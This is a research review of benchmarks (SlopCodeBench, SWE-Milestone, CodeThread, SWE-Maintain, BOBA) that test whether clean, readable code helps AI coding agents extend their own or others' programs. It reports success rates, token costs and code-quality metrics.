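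Writing clear code the first time may take a model far fewer tokens than cleaning up messy code later. If clear code takes 50,000 more tokens to write, saving 284,000 on the first later task would more than offset them. The study doesn't estimate how many extra tokens clear code takes to write. Its messy copies may also be worse than what a model would write without aiming for clarity, in which case the saving would be smaller.

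Suppose a developer sets the token penalty in training so that a typical 4-million-token task loses 0.1 points of reward. Using 7.1% fewer tokens would then add 0.0071 points per later task, about the same as raising the chance of success by 0.7 percentage points. A hard token limit could have a larger effect. On the CKAN task above, a cap of 12 million tokens would have stopped at least one run on the messy copy and none on the clean one.

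### Evidence from newer models

A search in early October 2026 found no direct replication of the SonarSource study, with the same model or newer ones. The closest is the code-review study by Gullstrand Heander and colleagues, which included the newer Sonnet 5. But it compared different projects, and only about one token in seven went to fixing code, so it provides little evidence about adding features.

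CodeScene, which sells the CodeHealth metric, claims a much larger effect. Its *Unhealthy code is burning your token usage* reports that writing tests and refactoring each take up to 50% more tokens in unhealthy code.

*Does clean code matter anymore?*, a small, informal test by the programmer fffej, found no saving from clean code. It compared a clean and a careless version of a program, each built in ten steps. Both worked and used about the same number of tokens and amount of time, so ten steps were too few to reach Fowler's design payoff line, the point where good design starts to save effort. Both versions had collected dead code, which fffej came to see as the main problem because every later agent has to read it. Removing it cut the careless version to 900 lines, compared with 1,250 for the clean one.

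## Agents extending their own programs: SlopCodeBench

In the SonarSource study, agents worked on code they hadn't written, and each task stood alone. But readable code is supposed to help an agent when it later builds on its own work. In SlopCodeBench, a benchmark led by Gabriel Orlanski of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, an agent writes a program from scratch and then extends it several times as new requirements arrive. In one experiment, the researchers also asked agents for cleaner code, which is the closest anyone has come to testing whether clean code helps the agent that writes it.

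### Only the files survive

The current version has 36 problems, each divided into three to eight steps called checkpoints, for a total of 196. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a specification with some examples but no tests. Snorkel AI, which helped fund the work, says on its official page, *SlopCode Bench*, that the tests are withheld deliberately because spotting edge cases is part of the job. The specification defines only the program's external behavior, such as the commands it accepts or the web requests it answers. The agent chooses the files, functions and data structures. Hidden tests then check the external behavior, as in the SonarSource study.

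Between steps, the system deletes the agent's session, command history and installed packages, leaving only its files. So at step 4 the agent knows its program only from reading it, although the same model, with the same habits, wrote it. Clear code should help the agent in this setting if it ever helps a model in its own later work.

The benchmark reports three success rates. The strict rate counts a step as solved if the program passes the step's tests and the agent has also solved every earlier step of the problem. The isolated rate ignores the earlier steps. The core rate is the most lenient, because the program only has to pass the tests of the step's main features.

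### Five steps of a code-search tool

One problem is to write a command-line tool that searches source code. In step 1, the tool searches only Python files, for exact text or for regular expressions (a standard notation for text patterns), and prints each match with its file, line and column. Step 2 adds JavaScript and C++, and each search rule can specify the languages it applies to.

Step 3 is harder because a rule can now be a piece of code with a placeholder, such as `print($X)`. This rule should match any call to `print` and record what appears in place of `$X`. If the same placeholder appears twice, both places must hold the same text. Plain text search can't do this reliably, because the tool has to identify where one expression ends and the next begins. The last two steps add automatic fixes, another way of selecting pieces of code, and more languages, such as Rust and Java. The tool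 must also handle fixes that overlap.

An agent can pass step 1 with one long function that searches and prints. If it separates finding a match from describing it, step 3 needs only a new way of finding. In a blog post on an earlier, 20-problem version of the benchmark, Orlanski describes how GPT-5.3 Codex got this right and then threw it away. This is a simplified version of its code after step 3, with invented names:

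```python
for rule in rules:
    if rule.kind == "exact":
        spans = find_exact(text, rule)
    elif rule.kind == "regex":
        spans = find_regex(text, rule)
    else:                        # new in step 3
        spans = None

    if spans is not None:
        for span in spans:
            results.append(describe(span, rule))
    else:
        for match in find_pattern(text, rule):
            ...                  # builds the same description again
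```

In step 1, the model made both kinds of search return their results in the same form, so one loop could describe them all. In step 3, it set that result to `None` and wrote a second loop beside the first. Anyone who later changes the output format has to change it in two places. By step 5, one agent's search function on this problem was 117 lines long and contained nearly all of the program's decisions.

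### Structural erosion and verbosity

The researchers measure two kinds of decline. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. Each function *f* gets a mass based on its cyclomatic complexity, CC, and its number of source lines, SLOC:

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f).

Erosion is the mass of all functions with a CC above 10, divided by the mass of all functions. Here is the calculation for an invented program of three functions:

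| Function | CC | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| `load_rules` | 2 | 9 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| `format_match` | 4 | 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| `find_matches` | 12 | 64 | 12 × 8 = 96 |

Only `find_matches` is above the threshold, so erosion is 96 / 118, or about 0.81. Moving two of its `if` statements into a helper would lower its CC to 10 and the program's erosion to 0, even though the code would be almost the same. Trivial edits can change erosion a lot in a small program, while in a large one such jumps partly average out.

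Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated. A line counts as wasteful if it matches any of 205 rules, one of which flags looping over `range(len(items))` where Python offers something simpler. If a 100-line program has 30 wasteful lines and 10 duplicated lines, and 5 lines are both, its verbosity is 0.35.

The verbosity score depends on the list. An older copy of the leaderboard from Snorkel AI gives GPT 5.5 a verbosity of 0.27, and the current one gives 0.32. Both show the same cost and erosion, so they appear to describe the same run. Neither verbosity nor erosion measures whether names are informative, and the complexity scores don't either.

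### How the programs decline

The researchers tested 15 agents. None solved any problem from beginning to end, and the best, GPT 5.5, strictly solved 14.8% of the steps. Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions in a program rose from 3.6 to 23.7.

One example is forge, a problem in which the agent builds a command-line tool for managing computing resources. Claude Opus 4.7 began with a 38-line `main` function that used a standard Python library to read command-line options. Over eight steps it replaced the library with its own loop, in which each of seven options had the same two branches, one for `--role admin` and one for `--role=admin`. It never wrote a helper for the repeated code. `main` grew to 240 lines, and its cyclomatic complexity rose from 13 to 92. Across the benchmark, most of the extra verbosity came from this kind of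 copying. Duplication grew by 96%, while the density of lines that broke the rules hardly changed.

The cost per step also rose by a factor of 2.2. Bad structure could be one reason, but later steps would cost more even in a well-designed program, because there is more code to read and more behaviour to preserve.

For comparison, the researchers scored 473 Python projects, taking up to 30 snapshots from the history of each.

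| | Human repositories | Agents' programs |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Average erosion | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Rise in verbosity per snapshot or step | 0.0022 | 0.0144 |
| Rise in erosion per snapshot or step | 0.0053 | 0.0264 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 53% | 77% |

The gap between the scores of agent and human code is large and hardly depends on a project's popularity. Growth rates are harder to compare, because one step of the benchmark adds a batch of features to a young program, whereas a commit to an established library may change ten lines out of 100,000. The agents also wrote mostly command-line tools and small web services, where the function that handles incoming commands easily becomes complex. The comparison shows that agents write code that scores worse than people's, but not that the worse code hindered them. Testing that would require comparing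 how agents perform on the same later tasks in human and agent code.

Orlanski's case studies suggest that messy code sometimes didn't hinder the agents at all. In circuit_eval, an eight-step problem about simulating digital circuits, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with a `main` function of 1,122 lines and four copies of the same sorting algorithm. GPT-5.3 Codex had one function of 954 lines. Opus still passed 553 of the 557 tests in the last step and Codex passed 554, so eight steps were too few for the messy code to cause many failures.

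Other early decisions did lasting harm because they rested on wrong assumptions, which clearer names would not have fixed. In a problem about a server that runs commands, Opus 4.6 decided in step 3 to reject a kind of input that it should have accepted. It failed seven more tests than Codex and was still seven behind two steps later. In a backup scheduler, Codex wrote a function that returned only whether a job was due, so the program could not represent a job that was due twice in the period being checked. Opus's version returned a list of times and passed 28 of 32 tests, while Codex's passed 21.

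In step 3 of the backup problem, the tidier design passed fewer tests. Codex moved its job settings into a strictly typed structure that checked for a valid destination as soon as it read a job. This met the new requirement, but older schedules had no destination, so 28 tests from earlier steps broke. Claude's looser code lacked the new check but still passed 53 of the 68 tests, compared with 18 for Codex's.

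### Asking for cleaner code

All of these comparisons leave code quality to the agent, but in the prompting experiment the researchers changed it on purpose. The basic prompt told the agent only to write a program that fully solves the specification, and said that nothing more was needed. A second prompt, called anti-slop, asked for clean, documented code without giant functions, grouped into files by purpose. It also listed habits to avoid, such as unusual defensive checks, heavy nesting, long chains of `if` and `else`, trivial wrappers and variables used only once. A third, called plan-first, told the agent to plan, write a simple solution, make sure it was correct and then refactor. It listed much the same bad habits.

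The table gives averages over all 196 steps. Cost is in dollars per step.

| Model | Prompt | Erosion | Verbosity | Strict | Isolated | Core | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | Basic | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% | 26.0% | 60.7% | 0.66 |
| | Anti-slop | 0.42 | 0.31 | 11.2% | 23.5% | 57.1% | 0.73 |
| | Plan-first | 0.55 | 0.40 | 8.2% | 21.4% | 62.2% | 0.68 |
| GPT 5.4 | Basic | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% | 23.5% | 62.8% | 0.72 |
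| | Anti-slop | 0.28 | 0.24 | 9.2% | 25.5% | 61.2% | 0.90 |
| | Plan-first | 0.39 | 0.30 | 9.7% | 25.0% | 63.3% | 0.83 |
| GPT 5.5 | Basic | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 1.51 |
| | Anti-slop | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% | 24.0% | 63.3% | 1.68 |
| | Plan-first | 0.29 | 0.25 | 8.2% | 24.0% | 67.3% | 1.61 |

The anti-slop prompt cut GPT 5.5's erosion by more than half, to well below the human average of 0.34, and brought its verbosity close to the human level. But GPT 5.5's strict rate fell from 14.8% to 9.2%, and its isolated and core rates fell by about four points each, which suggests that the erosion and verbosity scores don't capture what makes a program easy to extend in later steps. GPT 5.4's strict rate fell slightly, but its isolated rate rose by two points. GPT 5.3 Codex's strict rate stayed the same, while its isolated and core rates fell. MiniMax M2.7 also wrote less eroded code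 with the prompt, but it strictly solved only 5 steps with it and 4 without, too few to support a conclusion.

Cleaner code did not save money either. The anti-slop prompt raised the cost per step by 11% for GPT 5.3 Codex and GPT 5.5 and by 25% for GPT 5.4. In the payoff formula's terms, any savings on later steps (*ns*) within these episodes were smaller than the extra effort of writing cleaner code (*c*).

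If these runs had been training episodes with a reward of 1 for every strictly solved step, GPT 5.5 would have averaged 0.81 per problem with the basic prompt and 0.50 with the anti-slop prompt. If each step had been judged on its own, the averages would have been 1.53 and 1.31. On these figures, training would have pushed the model away from the cleaner style.

### Why the cleaner programs did no better

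Much of this could be chance. The number of steps GPT 5.5 solved strictly fell from 29 to 18, a drop of 5.6 percentage points. If the steps were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 3.3 points, so the drop is suggestive at most. But the steps are not independent, because one missed edge case in step 1 rules out a strict solution to every later step of that problem, and the whole drop could come from a handful of problems. Across all three models, the strict rate fell from 12.2% to 9.9% and the isolated rate from 25.9% to 24.3%. Neither change is distinguishable from noise, and a true benefit of one or two points wouldn't be either.

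The strict rate is also a poor test of whether cleaner code helps the agent later. Even GPT 5.5's best run had only 29 strict solutions over 36 problems, fewer than one per problem, so most of the score comes from the first step or two, before the agent has had to build much on its own code. The isolated rate is better because an agent can recover after an early mistake. But it still averages the first step, where the prompt can only hurt, with later steps, where it might help. If cleaner code does help, the gap should move in its favour as a problem goes on, and a single average can't show that.

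The prompt also included advice against abnormal defensive checks, but the hidden tests are full of edge cases, so an agent that takes the advice too far may leave out a check that a test requires. From the second step on, the prompt included an instruction to focus only on the new features. This may have stopped the agent from repairing earlier mistakes or reorganising its code to fit a new requirement, which is when good structure is supposed to help. Some of the advice was in tension, since it covered avoiding both giant functions and "a ton of helper methods". The basic prompt's only instruction was to write a correct program.

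The plan-first results partly fit this explanation. That prompt raised the core rate of all three models, by 0.8 points on average, but lowered the strict rate by 3.6 points. An agent that handled the main features as well as before but neglected edge cases would produce this pattern. But the anti-slop prompt lowered the core rate too, so neglected edge cases can't be the whole explanation.

A prompt gave the programs a cleaner start, but they still mostly got worse at about the usual pace. The exception was GPT 5.4. With the anti-slop prompt, its code was in better shape at the end of a problem than at the beginning, and it was the only model whose isolated rate improved with that prompt. The payoff argument would predict this, but the evidence is one model and a difference of four steps.

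The metrics may miss what makes code easy for an agent to extend, which would be the biggest problem for the argument. The researchers checked how well various measures of a program predict the next step.

| Measure of the current program | Correlation with passing the next step | Correlation with the next step's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.02 | 0.17 |
| Share of duplicated code | −0.04 | 0.11 |
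| Lines that break the rules, per line of code | −0.05 | 0.15 |
| Complexity of the most complex function | −0.12 | 0.36 |
| Total lines of code | −0.21 | 0.50 |

Erosion barely predicts whether the agent will pass the next step. It is slightly related to cost, which resembles the SonarSource study, where cleaner code reduced token use but not failures. Program length predicts both outcomes better than any measure of quality. Length may not cause either one, since a demanding problem produces both longer programs and harder next steps. But if length does matter, an agent could gain more by writing less code than by dividing it into neater functions.

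A prompt could therefore reduce erosion without making the agent's later work any easier. A better-controlled experiment would remove the prompt from the later steps. Researchers could take the programs that agents had written by step 3, tidy a copy of each without changing its behaviour, and have the same agent continue from both the original and the tidied copy with the basic prompt. Any difference in the remaining steps would then come from the code.

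This would also separate two questions that the prompting experiment combines. The result suggests that training wouldn't reward a model for obeying this particular prompt, but training doesn't have to produce the same set of habits. If the difference in reward were large enough to detect, training could keep a shared interface that makes step 3 easier and drop the ban on defensive checks.

### Newer models

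Snorkel AI has since added models from the second half of 2026 to its leaderboard. The leaderboard doesn't list the prompt used for each run, and effort levels vary, so small differences in score mean little.

| Model | Effort | Strict | Isolated | Core | Erosion | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | High | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 1.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Extra high | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% | 0.66 | 3.84 |
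| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 14.8% | 29.1% | 66.3% | 0.70 | 1.33 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 3.87 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 12.8% | 27.6% | 71.9% | 0.50 | 4.17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Extra high | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.4% | 0.47 | 7.91 |

GPT-6 Astra now has the highest strict rate, passing three more steps than GPT 5.5 did. Progress by this measure has been slow, and some of the newer models write more eroded code than GPT 5.5 did. But Astra's verbosity at its highest effort was 0.16, lower than the average human repository's.

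Two models appear twice, at different effort levels, which allows a rough check on the prompting result. More effort lowered erosion for both, but Astra solved slightly more steps, while Opus 5.5 solved slightly fewer and cost four times as much. As with the prompting result, cleaner code didn't reliably come with better results, though the evidence here is weak because more effort also changes much besides structure.

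### Starting from a human codebase

Two other benchmarks make agents build on their own earlier work but start with software that people wrote. SWE-CI follows a Python project commit by commit. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that two agents work together through the project's original sequence of changes, about 60 lines each, and can see the true tests. They therefore have much less to guess than an agent in SlopCodeBench.

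SWE-Milestone, originally called *EvoClaw*, uses larger steps. It groups the commits of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones. Each milestone adds a coherent piece of functionality, and the average one changes about 570 lines. A milestone becomes available once the agent has finished those it depends on, and every change the agent makes stays in the code.

Two quantities determine the score for a milestone. Recall is the share of the required new tests that the agent makes pass. Precision compares these repairs with the damage:

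precision = (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1),

where "broken" counts tests that used to pass and now fail. The score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR / (P + R), which stays low if either is low. An agent that fixes 16 of 20 required tests and breaks 4 others has a recall of 0.80, a precision of 0.81 and a score of about 0.80. If it breaks 64, precision falls to 0.21 and the score to 0.33. Breaking 64 tests is easy to do, because a typical milestone comes with over 6,000 tests that the agent must keep passing.

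When agents got each milestone as a separate task, starting from the project's correct code, the best models scored above 80%. When they had to continue from their own code, the highest score was 38.0%, from Claude Opus 4.6. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. Agents rarely finished a milestone completely. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest resolve rate, 13.4%, though its score was only about 24%. Opus 4.6 resolved 8.5% or 11.6%, depending on the agent software it ran in. The newest models in these results are from early 2026.

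Deng and colleagues traced the decline by plotting running totals of recall and precision over the course of a project. The recall total kept rising almost linearly, so agents were still adding features late on. The precision total levelled off because so many older tests were failing by then. In the runs of Opus 4.6, the researchers followed each broken test from the milestone where it first failed. At later milestones, a growing share of failures were carried over from earlier ones rather than new. Plain logic errors accounted for about 57% of the events in these chains of failures.

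From about a tenth of the way through to the halfway point, agents took fewer turns per milestone than when they did the same milestones separately, because they already knew the code. The typical ratio of turns between the two setups fell as low as 0.83. Near the end it rose sharply as agents tried to repair accumulated damage, though some gave up early. An agent that keeps its context needs readable code less at first, but this advantage seems to wear off.

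The drop from over 80% to 38% is best treated as a generous upper limit on what these agents could have gained from better-written earlier code. As with *EvoCode-Bench*, the agents' own code had bugs and missing features, and these mistakes probably account for most of the drop. Readable code might still have helped the agents find the mistakes sooner, but neither score can show that, because both count only which tests pass.

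## Later tasks on agent-written and human-written code: CodeThread and SWE-Maintain

SWE-Milestone's results mix the effects of poorly written code with those of bugs. Separating them requires giving an agent the same next task on two working versions of a program, one written by people and one partly by an agent. Two teams ran such experiments in 2026, and their results seem to conflict. In CodeThread, published in June, agents failed more often on agent-written code even though it passed its tests. In SWE-Maintain, published in October, agents did about as well on their own code as on the developers' when it passed its tests, and most of the trouble came from agent-written code that failed them.

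### The same fix on two versions of a function

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, by Patel, Hou and colleagues, introduces CodeThread, which starts from ordinary benchmark tasks. Each task supplies a snapshot of a project, a description of a bug or missing feature, the developers' fix, and tests. CodeThread deletes the bodies of a few functions but keeps their names and parameters. A model describes what each function did, including its arguments, return values, errors and edge cases, and an agent writes new bodies from that description. This gives two versions of the project, the developers' original and a copy in which an agent wrote a few of the functions.

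The agent then works on the benchmark's original bug report or feature request in each version of the code. The model, request and tests are the same both times, so a difference in success should come from who wrote those functions.

Before this step, a filter checks that the two versions behave alike. It keeps a task only if the agent's version passes every test that the original passed and still fails every test that the later fix should make pass. The second condition removes tasks in which the agent happened to fix the bug while rewriting the function, leaving nothing to fix later.

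The researchers started with 1,377 suitable tasks from four benchmarks, covering 78 repositories and ten programming languages. The filter removed many of them. Of the 441 SWE-bench Verified tasks, for example, 186 to 233 remained, depending on the model. The table shows how the resolve rate changed, in percentage points, when agents worked on agent-written instead of human-written functions. It covers only the 406 tasks that remained for all four models.

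| Benchmark | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

The largest drop was GLM's on SWE-bench Pro, from 45.2% to 32.0%. Agents did as well or better on agent-written code in four of the 16 comparisons, but these exceptions are weak evidence. FeatBench had only 16 shared tasks, so Claude's gain there was a difference of one task, and GPT-5's large drop was a difference of two. GPT-5's gain on SWE-bench Multilingual was also a difference of one task. Averaged over the models, the drop was 8.2 points on refactoring tasks, 6.3 on new features and 4.1 on bug fixes.

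The full results, which include tasks that only some of the models qualified for, are steadier. Across the four benchmarks combined, the drop was about 1 point for GPT-5, 5 points each for Claude and MiniMax, and 9 for GLM. In 454 cases, a model succeeded on one version and failed on the other. The success was on the human-written code in 292 of these cases (64.3%) and on the agent-written code in 162. Each model tried each version only once, so luck must account for many of these disagreements, but luck alone would split them about evenly. The difference of 130 cases, out of roughly 2,500 pairs, is a drop of about five points.

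### Differences that the tests missed

Patel and colleagues tested whether static metrics predicted how the cases turned out, as they should if agent-written functions were harder to work with because they were tangled or long-winded. Their regression covered the 405 of 454 cases with complete data and compared the two versions' cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity, number of statements and Halstead volume (a size measure based on counts of operators and operands). None predicted the outcome. The odds ratios were between 0.92 and 1.03, where 1 means no relationship, but the intervals were wide enough to allow a moderate effect.

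*Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?*, a conference version of the work, reports that complexity and verbosity rose more with agent-written code than with human-written code. However, these worse scores were not associated with the failures.

Small differences in behaviour did. A model acting as judge sorted each difference between the human and agent versions into one of ten categories, three of which concern faulty or unexpected input: adding or removing a check, silently substituting another value, and handling errors differently. When the agent's version had a difference of this kind, the odds that only the human-written version would lead to success were 1.83 times as high, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 2.92. An invented example shows how such a difference can slip past the filter:

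```python
# developers' version
def shipping_zone(order):
    return ZONES[order.country]

# agent's version
def shipping_zone(order):
    return ZONES.get(order.country, "standard")
```

The two functions are equally easy to read. They return the same answer for every country in `ZONES`, so tests that use only those countries pass on both. For any other country, the developers' version raises an error and the agent's version returns `"standard"`. Suppose the next task is to tell customers when the shop doesn't deliver to their country. An agent that does this by catching the error will pass the new tests on the developers' version but fail them on the agent's version, where the error never occurs.

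The real cases are similar. In a Go program, the developers' function stored the time of the latest heartbeat (a regular signal that a system is still running) whenever no error had occurred. The agent's version returned without storing it, and a test of the next task then found an empty date. In a TypeScript program, the agent added a property that disabled a menu option. The same property ended up on a new option in the next task, and all nine tests that expected an open dialog box failed.

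The judge's labels seem sound. A person who checked 50 of them agreed in 48 cases on whether the difference concerned input or errors, and using a second judge model gave a similar odds ratio of 1.70. Larger later edits on the agent's version and easier tasks also predicted an advantage for human-written code, though the larger edits may be a symptom of trouble rather than its cause. The regression as a whole explained little of the variation.

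The researchers also had a model judge trace failures in 262 cases where only the human-written version had led to success and the agent's functions differed in more than style. The difference survived the later edit unchanged in 86% of these cases, but the judge could connect it to the failing test in only 54 (21%). That share may understate the difference's importance. If luck caused about as many failures on agent-written code as on human-written code, it would account for about 160 of the 292 cases in which only the human-written version led to success. The 54 traced failures would then be about two-fifths of the remaining 130. The rest of those 130 have no known cause, though poor names or confusing logic could have contributed.

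### Two histories for every task

CodeThread stops after one later task and includes only agent code that works. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) follows agents for longer and keeps their mistakes in the code. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 episodes from 50 Python repositories. Each episode consists of three changes that the project's developers made, in their original order. The changes are small, typically 17 lines in a single file.

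An agent makes the second and third changes twice. In the developer history, it starts from the code left by the developers' own patches. In the agent history, it starts from the code it produced in the earlier steps, whether or not that code was correct. Each step begins in a fresh session, with the same instruction and hidden tests in both histories, so the starting code is the only planned difference.

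The researchers replayed the developers' patches in order and confirmed that the tests for earlier changes kept passing, apart from a few that a later change deliberately made obsolete. So if an earlier test fails in the agent history, the agent's own code must be responsible.

Five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each ran with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, giving 1,996 pairs of later tasks. Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they built on their own history than on the human-written one (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2). When all earlier tests also had to pass, the success rate was 19.6% with the agents' own history and 33.6% with the human-written one, a gap of 14.0 points. Both rates were lower with the agents' own history in all ten combinations of system and model. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the difference was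 1.8 points in the opposite direction on the first change of each episode, where both histories start from identical code.

The loss in success rate grew from 4.0 points on the second change to 7.2 on the third. But when an agent succeeded from both starting points, it used only about 3% more tokens on its own code, a difference that could easily be zero.

### Code debt and inherited test failures

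Pan and colleagues distinguish two possible reasons for the loss. The first is code debt, where the agent's earlier code passes its tests but is hard to build on. Readable code should reduce this problem. The second is inherited test failures, where the earlier code is wrong and tests of earlier tasks already fail when the next task begins. Preventing these failures requires more correct code, whether or not it is readable.

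To separate the two, the researchers divided the pairs by whether the agent's starting code passed all earlier tests. The success rates in the table require the new tests and all earlier tests to pass, while the last column counts only the new task.

| Agent's starting code | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's code | Difference in points | Difference on new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
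| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 | −7.6 |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 | −1.4 |
| Passes, and next task not already done | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 | −1.1 |

About two-thirds of the later tasks started from code that already failed earlier tests. In 28% of these cases, the agent had produced no valid change in the previous step. In 38%, the code ran but gave wrong results, and in 26%, the tests used functions or attributes that were missing or had different parameters.

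Much of the 21.9-point difference comes from how the measure is defined, because an inherited failure counts against the agent until it repairs the fault. When only the new task is scored, inherited failures don't count, but agents still solved it 7.6 points less often. Some of those failures might have occurred only because the agent's function names didn't match the ones the tests expected. But where the code ran and gave wrong results, the loss on the new task was still 4.4 points.

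The loss disappeared when the starting code passed all earlier tests. The last row of the table excludes tasks that the agent had already completed by accident and a few that the researchers couldn't check. In that row, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code, with an interval from −0.5 to +6.1. Pan and colleagues conclude that any disadvantage of working agent code is at most half a point.

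That conclusion holds only for the stricter measure. On the new task alone, the estimated loss is 1.1 points, with an interval from a loss of 3.8 to a gain of 1.6. The two measures differ because agents that started from the developers' code broke earlier tests more often. If a training reward depended only on each new task's tests, the relevant figure would be the 1.1-point loss, which is consistent with a modest code debt.

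### How a mistake spreads

A case from SWE-Maintain shows how an inherited failure can harm the next task. The library python_unidiff reads patches, the text files that list changes to code. Claude Code, running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had to add a function that builds a set of patches from a string. Slightly simplified, the two versions were:

```python
# developers' version
def from_string(cls, data):
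    return cls(StringIO(data))

# agent's version
def from_string(cls, data):
    return cls(data.splitlines())
```

`StringIO` makes a string behave like an open file, which the rest of the library requires. `splitlines()` also produces the lines one by one but removes the line endings, so the agent's code failed tests that were hidden from it. The next task was to let the library's main constructor accept strings directly. The agent used `StringIO` and passed when it started from the developers' code, but it used `splitlines()` again and failed when it started from its own.

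The agent's function is one clear line, and nothing suggests that the agent had trouble reading it. The agent reused a wrong method because it was already in the code. Readable code would not have prevented this failure and may have made the mistake easier to copy.

Other recent benchmarks also find that agents build on mistakes instead of noticing them. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents passed the next stage of a feature 70.2% of the time after passing a stage and 22.6% of the time after failing one. *ChainSWE* (2026), which has agents fix several bugs in one repository, attributes 48% of failures on later bugs to earlier events in the chain. Task difficulty could explain some of this, since a feature that is hard at one stage is probably hard at the next.

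The benchmark in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) gives agents 20 successive requests on one project. The requests that followed an unnoticed mistake were harder than average, but this doesn't fully explain why agents failed them. Agents failed the same requests 9 to 19 percentage points less often when they started from the developers' code at that point in the project instead of their own.

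Agents often failed to fix mistakes they could have avoided, mostly because they had no reason to look for them. In *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), agents received a request together with another agent's finished but faulty attempt at it, and no hint that anything was wrong. On long coding tasks, 59 to 88% of the failed runs ended with the same tests failing as at the start, though the same agents passed most of those tests when they began from scratch. In *BOBA*, agents repaired 8 to 30% of newly failing tests at the next request without any message, and 28 to 60% when told only that verification had failed.

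Clear code could supply such a reason if it showed what the program was supposed to do, as a good variable name can. But `from_string` is already a good name, and it doesn't indicate that line endings matter. A comment about line endings would have helped, but an agent that knew enough to write one would probably have written the function correctly.

### Why the two results differ

In both experiments, agents worked on agent-written code that passed its tests. CodeThread's results imply that they did about five points worse on it than on human-written code. SWE-Maintain's imply a loss of about one point on the new task, or none by the stricter measure. Cuadron and Gupta's results are closer to SWE-Maintain's. They had eleven models retry each request until their code passed every test, then compared that code with the developers' as a base for the next request. The models did 1 point worse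 on their own code on average, with differences ranging from a loss of 3.6 points to a gain of 0.8. Three did reliably worse: Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2.

The best-supported explanation for the larger negative effect in CodeThread is that the agent's code changed behaviour the tests didn't check. The agent rewrites existing functions from a description, and any behaviour the description leaves out may be lost. The next request then concerns the same part of the code. In SWE-Maintain, only 61% of later changes touched a file that an earlier change in the episode had also touched, and about a quarter were unrelated to the earlier ones, so unnoticed differences had fewer chances to affect later work.

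Differences between the agent's code and the developers' code still mattered sometimes. In SWE-Maintain's parse_crontab project, the first task was to make a scheduling library work under Python 3, which lacks the older function `xrange`. The developers defined `xrange` once for the whole module, while the agent replaced it only inside the function that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for the first two tasks. But code from later commits also used `xrange`, so 8 of the third task's 10 tests failed on the agent's version with an undefined name. There was no overall loss, either because such cases were rare or because successes elsewhere offset them.

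Tests written for the developers' code may also have widened the gap in CodeThread. A test can depend on a detail of an earlier human implementation that no instruction mentions. *BOBA* removed 14 of its chains because a model had failed a test when it started from its own code but passed the same test when it started from the developers'. Pan and colleagues checked whether later instructions depended on details of the developers' earlier patches, whereas CodeThread uses the original benchmarks' tests unchanged. However, removing chains because agent code did worse can also remove real maintenance problems, so *BOBA*'s small gap may be a slight underestimate.

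Newer models may write code that is easier to extend, or cope better with code that isn't. CodeThread's models date from 2025 and early 2026, while the other two experiments used models from mid-2026 onwards. But the results within each experiment don't fit this explanation well. GPT-5 was the oldest of CodeThread's four models and had the smallest drop. In *BOBA*, Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, had the largest loss, while its successor Opus 5.5 lost only 0.6 points. Nobody has yet run CodeThread with newer models, which would test the explanation more directly than comparing benchmarks.

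Task size doesn't fully explain the differences in results. CodeThread's biggest drop was on SWE-bench Pro, whose fixes are much larger than the 17-line changes in SWE-Maintain. But Claude and MiniMax also lost 5 to 6 points on SWE-bench Verified, where the typical fix changes only 7 lines. The requests in *BOBA* typically involve changing 73 lines in three files, almost the same as the Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro, but *BOBA* found no comparable loss. Project size could still matter. Half the repositories in *BOBA* started with fewer than about 430 lines of code, so an agent could read the whole program and had little need for good structure.

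The tasks in SWE-Maintain's passing group are also easier. Starting from the developers' code, agents succeeded on 54.3% of them, compared with 23.7% in the failing group. An agent whose earlier work passes every test is probably in an episode that suits it. This doesn't favour either history, because the researchers compare both on the same tasks, but the result may not hold for harder tasks. Agents might fail on those when the code is poorly written, even if they can manage easy tasks on such code.

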